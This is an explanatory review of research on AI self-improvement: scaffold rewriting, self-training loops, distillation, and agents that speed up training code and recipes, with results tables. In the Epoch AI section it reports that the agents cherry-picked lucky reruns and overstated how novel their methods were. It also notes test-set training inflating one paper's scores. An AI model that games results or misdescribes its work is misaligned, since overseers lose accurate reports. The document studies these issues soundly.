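| 2 | The improved agent is itself a better improver |
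| 3 | Progress keeps accelerating on the same budget |

Weco claimed only Level 1 because its test for Level 2 showed faster convergence but no higher final result.

### An improver that remembers

Hyperagents gave themselves memory, among other abilities, and this seems an obvious way for an improver to get better with practice. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu tested memory separately. Hu started from ACE, the system that adds lessons to a playbook, and gave the part that writes the lessons its own memory. The agent met each task only once, so it had to learn from a sequence of different tasks. In one version, the improver first built up its memory by retrying tasks offline.

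On AppWorld, neither version reliably did better than ACE without the extra memory. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse. Because AppWorld's tasks resemble one another, the agent can easily reuse its experience, so the ordinary playbook may already have captured most of what there was to learn. On Toolathlon, whose tasks are harder and more varied, even ordinary ACE brought no consistent gain.

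Hu's result is compatible with the transfer test in *Hyperagents*, where the initial improver was so bare that it often couldn't repair an answer format, and keeping records was one of several things it added. ACE, by contrast, already had a sensible procedure for learning from attempts. Adding the first few missing parts to an improver may bring large gains, and later additions much less, as with the repairs that coding agents make to themselves.

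### What the surveys of 2026 conclude

Nobody has yet shown an agent improving itself, becoming a better improver, and then improving faster than before on the same budget for several rounds. Wen and colleagues also found no reliable acceleration in their September 2026 survey. They think the main constraints are the quality of feedback, updates that interfere with one another, and the lack of independent validation. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement*, a November 2026 review, counts AIDE²'s eight-day run among the documented results but leaves open the empirical question of whether such gains would keep compounding outside bounded benchmarks.

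## Weight updates and the distillation of scaffolded behavior

When edits to an agent's scaffold stop helping, developers can train its model. If training raises the score, the task had room for improvement, but the old weights may not have been the obstacle, since a better search for scaffolds might have brought the same gain. GEPA's rewritten prompts, for example, did better on average than one form of reinforcement learning.

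### Training after scaffold edits stall

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, tried both methods on the same three tasks. Their system, from the company Hexo Labs, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the solver and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the improver. After each run, the improver reads the logs and either rewrites the scaffold or trains the solver's model. The training adjusts a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) and leaves the original ones alone. On all three tasks, the improver began with scaffold edits and switched to training when they stopped helping:

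| Task | Start | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits, then training | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Graphics-processor program, runtime in microseconds (lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Denoising of gene data, score from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

In the first task, LawBench, the agent chooses which of 191 criminal charges fits the facts of a Chinese court case. The second task is to speed up an operation used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The third is to fill in missing measurements of gene activity in single cells.

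The details don't fully support Hebbar and colleagues' conclusion that training gave the model knowledge that no scaffold could. On the denoising task, the first trained version added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The scaffold edits had not produced those lines, but a scaffold could contain them. On LawBench, the edits had built a conventional text classifier that works with short sequences of characters. Training then taught the model to write better classification programs, which is a useful skill but not knowledge of Chinese law.

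The LawBench result has a more serious problem. The benchmark has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases, but the paper describes the training runs as programs executed on the test cases, so the model was training on the same cases that measured its final score. Luck alone can't explain the whole 20-point gain. At 50% accuracy on 913 cases, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the best of 10,000 equally good programs would score only about six points too high. But repeated training on test scores can inflate them in other ways, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain on new cases.

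The comparison also gives training an advantage, because it always came after the scaffold edits and built on them. Hebbar and colleagues don't report how much computation either phase used. The improver decided when the scaffold edits had stalled, and improvers can be poor judges of that. In Evo-Bench, one improver spent its last seven rounds on small variations, though another reached a much higher score with the same solver. A fair test would have given further scaffold edits as much computation as training used.

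### Program search with and without training

For the graphics-processor program, another experiment partly fills this gap. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, worked on the same operation with the same model. Their method, TTT-Discover, is a program search similar to AlphaEvolve, except that it trains the model on its own attempts after each batch. A run has 50 batches of 512 programs and costs about $500. The researchers also tried the search without training, and tried both versions without building on earlier programs. Every version produced 25,600 programs, and the fastest took this many microseconds:

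| | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training after each batch | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training reduced the best runtime by 42% when attempts built on earlier programs, but made almost no difference when each attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier programs mattered more than training, but only versions that combined the two beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. The comparison holds the number of programs constant, so it doesn't account for the extra computation that training needs.

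The table also casts doubt on whether SIA's scaffold edits had reached their limit when they stopped at 12,483 microseconds, since a better search with the same fixed model reached 2,061. The two teams may have timed their programs differently, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. If the times are comparable, a better search could have removed about nine tenths of the runtime that SIA removed through training.

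Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximize

$$J=\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is a program's reward and $\beta$ is a positive number that the method adjusts during the run. A program's influence on the training is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. With $\beta = 2$, a program with a reward of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 1, and with a larger $\beta$ the best programs dominate. When the researchers used the average reward instead and kept the rest of the method, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with fixed weights.

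Results on other problems were mixed. TTT-Discover lowered AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model reached 0.380906, so more than a third of the improvement needed no training. The trained model's programs would have won two past programming contests. Independent attempts would have come fourth in one and well below the top five in the other, but they couldn't build on earlier programs, so the difference isn't due to training alone. On the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves, TTT-Discover reached 0.959, short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

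Training seems to help small models too. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.5 billion weights to pack 26 circles into a square, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. After 200 batches of 512 programs, the best sum averaged 2.350 with training and 2.027 without, across three runs of each. Tripling the number of batches raised the fixed model's average only to 2.099. On another problem, finding a matrix with a large determinant, tripling the batches did let the fixed model overtake the trained one, with an average of 0.492 against 0.481.

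A trained model can also apply what it has learned to new problems. Wang and colleagues stopped training the circle-packing model after 150 batches and gave it other mathematical problems. It made faster progress than the original model, and its average results often matched those of models trained on the new problems. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted answers brought no such benefit over the fixed model, so the circle-packing training had taught it more than the format. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, starts every search with the same weights. If skills keep carrying over, a model that trains during each search could get better at searching, but the experiment covered only one step of this process.

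Training can also make a model worse. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, trained gpt-oss-120b for one to five steps on a set of GPU programs. Before these steps, 53.3% of single attempts were correct and faster than the standard code, compared with 30.6% for the best trained version. Barnes attributes the drop to a loss of variety, because training made early, mediocre solutions more likely, and the fastest programs were among those the model was unlikely to produce.

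Barnes suggests that TTT-Discover avoided this because its problems gave less frequent rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, since TTT-Discover also sped up GPU programs and used continuous scores. Other differences between the methods probably matter more. TTT-Discover trained for 50 steps, built on earlier programs and favored the best solutions, whereas Barnes trained briefly with a more standard objective.

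### The distillation loop

TTT-Discover trains a model to solve one problem. Distillation has a broader aim, which is a model that does by itself what it could previously do only with a scaffold. A round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts many tasks using its scaffold, which may include a detailed workflow, a search or repeated attempts.
2. A verifier rejects the bad attempts.
3. The model trains on the remaining ones, with some or all of the scaffold's instructions removed, so it has to learn to behave the same way without them.
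4. The researchers put the scaffold around the new model, which should now produce better attempts, and start again.

When the removed instructions are a prompt, researchers call the third step context distillation, a method that a team at Anthropic described in 2021. Let $C$ be the prompt, $x$ a task, $W$ the old weights and $W'$ the new ones. Training then reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid C,x)\,\big\|\,p_{W'}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

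a measure of how much the new model's answers without the prompt differ from the old model's answers with it. The measure is zero when the two behave identically. This step only moves an ability from the prompt into the weights. For the loop to bring progress, the scaffold and verifier must first produce better answers than the model gives on its own.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go with a loop of this kind. A neural network proposed moves, and a search explored where they led. The network was then trained to predict the search's chosen moves and the game's winner. A better network improved the next search, and the rules of the game determined the winner, so there was no risk of a verifier scoring a loss as a win. But the network never fully absorbed the search. In AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, the final network was rated 3,055 Elo by itself and 5,185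 with the search.

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied the idea to language models. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning if the final answer was right. If the answer was wrong, they gave the model the right one and had it try to write reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on the reasoning they had kept and repeated the process. Bad reasoning can lead to a right answer, so this filter was weaker than AlphaZero's. AlphaProof, a later system, has an almost perfect filter because it trains on mathematical proofs that a computer has checked.

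### Two cycles of workflow search and training

Research reports and trading strategies have no exact verifier, so the model may have to judge its own work. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) focus on the first step of the loop. They argue that developers can use an agent's logs to train later models, so a better scaffold is valuable for the data it produces as well as its immediate results. Their system rewrites a prompt that describes a team of agents, including what information each agent passes on and the order in which they work. After each round, a model compares the new output with the previous one, and a second model uses the history of these comparisons to revise the prompt.

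Lee and colleagues tested it on 30 research-programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting beat the same model at its maximum setting on 20 of the 30 tasks, at 7% lower cost. The edits soon became small. On a similarity scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, the first revision scored 0.82 against the original prompt, and each of the next three scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the one before. They didn't train a model on the logs, so they couldn't show that outputs the judges preferred would also make better training data.

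Three months later, much the same team did train a model. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MASS, in which Qwen3.6-27B does the tasks, improves the workflows and judges the results. For each of eight training tasks, the model searches for a good workflow, uses it 18 times and compares the results in a tournament. The best 15 go into the training data, though one run ended early, which left 119 in all. The researchers delete the workflow from the main agent's prompt before training. The trained model then searches for new workflows, and the cycle repeats.

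They completed two cycles and tested the models without any of the workflows:

| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench, score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, share of requirements met | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench, normalized score | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
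| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The model improved on the research tasks (the first four rows) but not on ordinary programming. The largest gain, on MLR-Bench, came from finishing more often. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the final model delivered 50. The average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

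The model had clearly learned part of the workflows. In 110 attempts at the team's own research tasks, the original model successfully delegated work to another agent once, compared with 48 times after the first training cycle and 87 after the second. But the original model could already coordinate a team of agents when told to. On these tasks, outside judges preferred the first trained model's work to the original's 62.4% of the time. When both models received a general instruction to organize a team, that share fell to 53.5%. Much of the training's effect was apparently to make the model organize a team without being told to.

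The trained model also fell far short of the original model with its optimized workflows. Judges preferred the trained model's work to the best results from those workflows only 17.3% of the time. As in AlphaGo Zero, one round of training transferred only some of the scaffold's benefit, so the scaffold was still worth keeping.

MASS also provides evidence on whether a better agent is a better improver. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own workflows and the trained model's, and judges preferred the results from the trained model's workflows 64% of the time. The trained model was also a better judge. Its agreement with outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two.

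So training on examples of doing research also improved the skills the next cycle depends on. The second cycle may have brought a larger gain than the first. On three tasks outside the training data, judges preferred the first trained model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the second trained model to the first 60.8% of the time. Three tasks and two cycles are too few to establish that the gains are accelerating.

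### Why self-training levels off

Improvement slowed in older loops that ran for more rounds. In Google's ReST-EM, described by Singh and colleagues in 2023, a model repeatedly generated answers and was trained on the correct ones over several rounds. On mathematics, later rounds added less than the first. On programming, nearly all the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted a small set of problems.

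A faulty verifier alone can cause such a slowdown. In the earlier example, the agent is right 10% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model imitate those answers perfectly, its success rate rises to 69%. In the second round, the verifier accepts every answer the model produces, so filtering removes nothing and the success rate stays at 69% from then on. Real models imitate imperfectly and learn things that help with other tasks, which spreads the gains over several rounds.

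A perfect verifier removes this limit, and the model then learns to solve every training task it has solved at least once. It still can't learn from the tasks it never solves, because they provide no correct answers to train on.

*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between a model's ordinary answers and the same answers after the model has filtered them. It reports that the gap nearly disappeared after two or three rounds of self-training in both small and large models. The models' answers also became less varied, which left fewer unusual solutions for later rounds to build on.

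The loop can start again if something new enters it, such as harder tasks, a better verifier or a scaffold that solves tasks the old one couldn't. *Harness-S* (2026) tries other scaffolds from a fixed set when the agent fails with its usual one, then trains the model on the successful attempts. Scaffold edits and training can therefore build on each other for a while, as long as the edits still lead to new successes.

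### Whether training adds new solutions

How far such a loop can go depends partly on whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing good answers more likely. Suppose a model solves one task 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a task at least once in 100 attempts falls from 93% to 50%.

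Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did better than the original models when given one attempt, but the originals often solved more problems when given many. Training on answers from a stronger model did add new solutions, which suggests that the limit came from models learning only from their own successes.

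NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) directly challenged this conclusion. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. Short training on familiar kinds of problems may therefore mostly improve abilities a model already has, while longer and more varied training can add new ones.

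Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) question the use of coverage on mathematics problems, arguing that it counts lucky guesses, which become common when a model gets hundreds of attempts. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained models did better even with many attempts. This objection is weaker for programming, where guesses rarely pass a good set of tests.

The program searches are useful evidence here because their scores have no obvious maximum and don't reward lucky guesses. With fixed weights, gpt-oss-120b made 25,600 independent attempts without producing a program that ran in under 5,352 microseconds. The same fixed model reached 2,061 microseconds by building on its earlier programs, so independent attempts badly underestimate what the old weights can do. Training reduced the time to 1,203 microseconds with the same number of attempts. A much longer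 search with fixed weights might also have reached that time, but if it needed a million times as many programs, training would in practice have added a new ability.

### How newer models absorb older scaffolds

Companies train new models on far more data than the 119 examples in MASS, and the newer models seem to need less scaffolding. The public SWE-bench leaderboard shows this for the 100-line mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, it lists these scores:

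| Model | Release | Score with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 21.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 70.6% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 rounds of scaffold rewriting to bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50.0%. The next Claude model scored slightly higher in a scaffold with hardly any features, though it was tested on the full 500 tasks rather than a subset of 200. A model can learn in training to do many of the things that the Darwin Gödel Machine added to its scaffold, such as checking a repair before submitting it.

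These scores don't prove that the models learned those habits from scaffolded agents. The companies publish little about their training data, and a newer model may simply be better at programming or have seen more of the benchmark's answers. The pattern is similar on the research tasks in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, which don't involve that benchmark's answers. Four rounds of scaffold edits made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much better, but it still didn't consistently match the newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7, which had no such edits. MASS is better evidence that a model can absorb scaffolded behavior, because its researchers knew exactly what went into the training and could count how often the model delegated work afterward.

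A simple scaffold also has to let the model use what it has learned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and only 19.0% with the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold, which was also simple but had a poor file editor.

Training can't replace every part of a scaffold, either. A model can learn when to search the web or run a test, but it still needs software to carry out the search or test. A model also can't learn a company's private rules from data that doesn't contain them. The agents in Evo-Bench gained most from new web tools, which changing the weights would not have supplied.

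Even where a model has the tools it needs, scaffold edits can still help, as ELITE's gains with Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent showed.

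## What fixed-model agents contribute to training later models

Distillation trains the next model on an agent's successful answers. An agent can also help build that model by speeding up the training code, tuning the training recipe or taking over some of the research. The agent's weights stay the same during this work, and the benefit appears only after someone trains the next model with the improved code or recipe.

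### A 23% faster kernel and 1% less training time

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search, sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the kernel became 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so existing Gemini models helped speed up the training of later ones.

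The total saving is much smaller because training includes a lot of other work. If the kernel takes up a share $f$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the new training time as a share of the old is

$$1-f+\frac{f}{s}.$$

With $s = 1.23$, the saving is about $0.19f$, so a 1% saving means the kernel's share of training time, $f$, was about 5%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time through savings of 1% each would take 69 successive savings, each from a new source.

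AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the rule reduces this wasted capacity. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Only some of the recovered capacity goes to training models.

Both results are easy to check. The evaluator timed each kernel on real chips, using some matrix sizes held out from the search, and a simulator tested the scheduling rule before engineers put it into use. The kernel search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. But AlphaEvolve benefits only when a new Gemini model arrives, and Novikov and colleagues say that this feedback loop takes months and that the gains have been moderate so far.

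### Thousands of small training runs

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent tune a training recipe. According to VentureBeat, the agent gets a training script and a fixed budget, typically five minutes on one graphics processor. It changes something in the script, such as the number of layers, then trains a small model and measures its validation loss (its error on text kept out of training). If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

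In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied them to a larger model, and the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each change contributed about 0.6% on average. Fortune (2026) also reports the 11% gain and notes that the larger model was still fairly small. Another run, on eight processors, had kept 29 of 276 changes when Garry's List reported on it.

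*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect. The speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model efficiently. In the track that Prime Intellect chose, contestants try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and related settings. Over two weeks, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

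The agents needed a lot of help from people. They combined ideas from human contestants' public submissions, and Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work. In one phase, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they did not improve on the baseline.

In August, the company repeated the experiment without internet access, with 18 models and 153 runs. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a result counted only if eight training runs with fixed random seeds beat the target loss on average by a set margin. The agents could not edit the program that checked this. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human recipe needed 2,600. The table shows six of the models:

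| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, an average of 37 a day. It was still finding improvements late in the run, including one that saved 31 steps and came from retesting an idea that had failed earlier. As on EdgeBench, changing the model had a larger effect than running the agent longer. Fable 5 got slightly further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three.

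The scaffold mattered less here. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in a scaffold where it could build its own research tools and 2,974 in its standard one. That 44-step gap is about as large as the typical difference between two runs of the same model in the same scaffold. The company continued only the most promising run of each model, so luck probably makes all the results look a little better.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones. GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 in August. Access to other people's ideas may explain the better result in May, although it also had far more time then. It is unclear whether these recipes would save anything in training a large model. The competition counts steps, not how long each one takes, and Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that the methods would scale.

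### Inventing a training method

The speedrun rewards many small improvements to a known recipe. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a whole method. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to match the gain from SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

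Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the two are compared after similar amounts of time. A generous reading gives 35%, but the method also slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and picked the luckiest, and both described their methods as more novel than they were. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers had to check every result by hand, which used up much of the time the agents saved.

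Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

One method is a small sample, and another might have been easier to find. But the contrast with the speedrun is plausible. In the speedrun, an agent can accumulate many small gains and measure each one within an hour or so. A new method may look worse than the old one until someone tunes it, and Prime Intellect found that weaker models dropped ideas after a single bad run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that progress on narrow, easily checked tasks is weak evidence of progress on open-ended research.

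### AI-written code and the speed of research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Those figures measure activity, and Anthropic itself thinks the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more progress. The share of code written by AI also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders had earlier put it at 90%, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed it at the time.

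In a March 2026 survey of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true factor to be somewhat lower, partly because programmers tend to overestimate such gains.

In a controlled test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. But the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups of real training.

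Claude agents have also done a complete research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A judge model preferred Mythos Preview's next step 64% of the time when researchers had taken a wrong turn, but it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time when the researchers had already chosen well.

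Amdahl's law applies to this work too. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 56% as long, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. An agent may finish a task in two hours that took a person days, but that work can't affect Claude's weights until the next training run.

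The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked directly on another model's weights when it carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's index of AI research tasks. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates none of the GPT-5.6 models as reaching the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and planned a fully automated researcher for March 2028.

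According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists two warning levels for machine-learning research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, and reports that neither has been reached. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models tried some of Epoch AI's real work tasks and none met the standard for an employee.

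None of these figures measures how much sooner a model appeared because earlier models had helped to build it.

### A common scale for scaffolds and training

A scaffold that adds ten points on a benchmark and a kernel that saves 1% of training time are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such improvements into training compute. Let $P(F)$ be the score of a model trained with an amount of compute $F$, and let $P_C(F)$ be the score of the same model with a new scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain $G$ is the number that satisfies

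$$P(G\cdot F)=P_C(F).$$

If tenfold more training compute would add 20 points, a scaffold that adds 10 points has a gain of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the same scaffold adds only 2 points to the next model, its gain there is about 1.3. The gain therefore depends on the scaffold, model and task. It can't be calculated when the scaffold provides something that no amount of training could, such as a tool that fetches today's news.

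Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of selecting answers and methods of generating training data. Most of these brought a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. The estimates cover older models and are now mainly of historical interest. The team ran no new experiments, and some of the methods involved a little extra training. Updating the estimates for today's leading models is difficult because companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

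On this scale, the improvements to training look tiny. If the time saved goes into longer training on the same chips, AlphaEvolve's kernel gives a gain of about 1.01x and Karpathy's 20 changes give about 1.12x. About 14 successive improvements the size of Karpathy's would multiply to a factor of 5.

A saving in training helps with every task the new model does and can carry over to later models, whereas a scaffold's gain may apply to a single benchmark and shrink once a newer model can do the same things without the scaffold.

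### What happens between two releases

So far, the gains from scaffold work on a fixed model have usually slowed within days. Fable 5 was still improving after more than a week, but at a fraction of its initial speed. People who expect scaffold work to drive progress by itself can point to agents that keep finding improvements with fixed weights. Philipp Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a fixed model can keep improving if it has a reliable verifier and an environment it can change. If this could continue indefinitely, agents would improve between releases at a steady or rising pace, and an old model with a year of scaffold work might keep up with a new one.

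Another view is that a scaffold adds a limited amount on top of each model, so scores would rise quickly after a release and flatten until the next one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. One setting kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed its history when it got too long. In one game, no leading model gets past the first level with the official scaffold, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. A developer can switch on such settings only once. Schmid describes an agent that raised Kimi K3 from 69 to 79 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in 17 hours for about $50, which also fits a quick rise after a release.

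If every model gains a factor of 5 from its scaffold, progress from one model to the next is as fast as it would be without scaffolds, because the factor cancels out. Scaffold work would speed up long-term progress only if the factor grew from model to model. The experiments with stronger solvers mostly suggest that it shrinks, since stronger solvers often gained less.

Even if agents' scores flatten between releases, scaffold work could still matter a great deal by helping agents build the next model sooner or make it better. If releases are six months apart and half of that time goes into research that agents can speed up, doubling its speed would shorten the interval to 4.5 months. However fast the research became, the interval could not fall below three months unless the rest of the work, such as the main training run, also got shorter.

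Models' time horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every four, according to Anthropic. Agents' contributions could explain that acceleration, but so could the growing amounts of money and computing power that companies put into training. To separate these effects, a company could train small models to a fixed quality with and without agents' help and compare the total costs, including those of running the agents and checking their work.

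Even if scaffolds add only a limited amount to each model, they can still speed up the training of the next one. Schmid expects agents to write new parts for their own scaffolds and developers to train on the logs that are good enough. Each new model would then raise $C$, the ceiling in the equation for compounding, while scaffold edits alone may leave it unchanged. One round of this larger loop takes months because it includes training a model.
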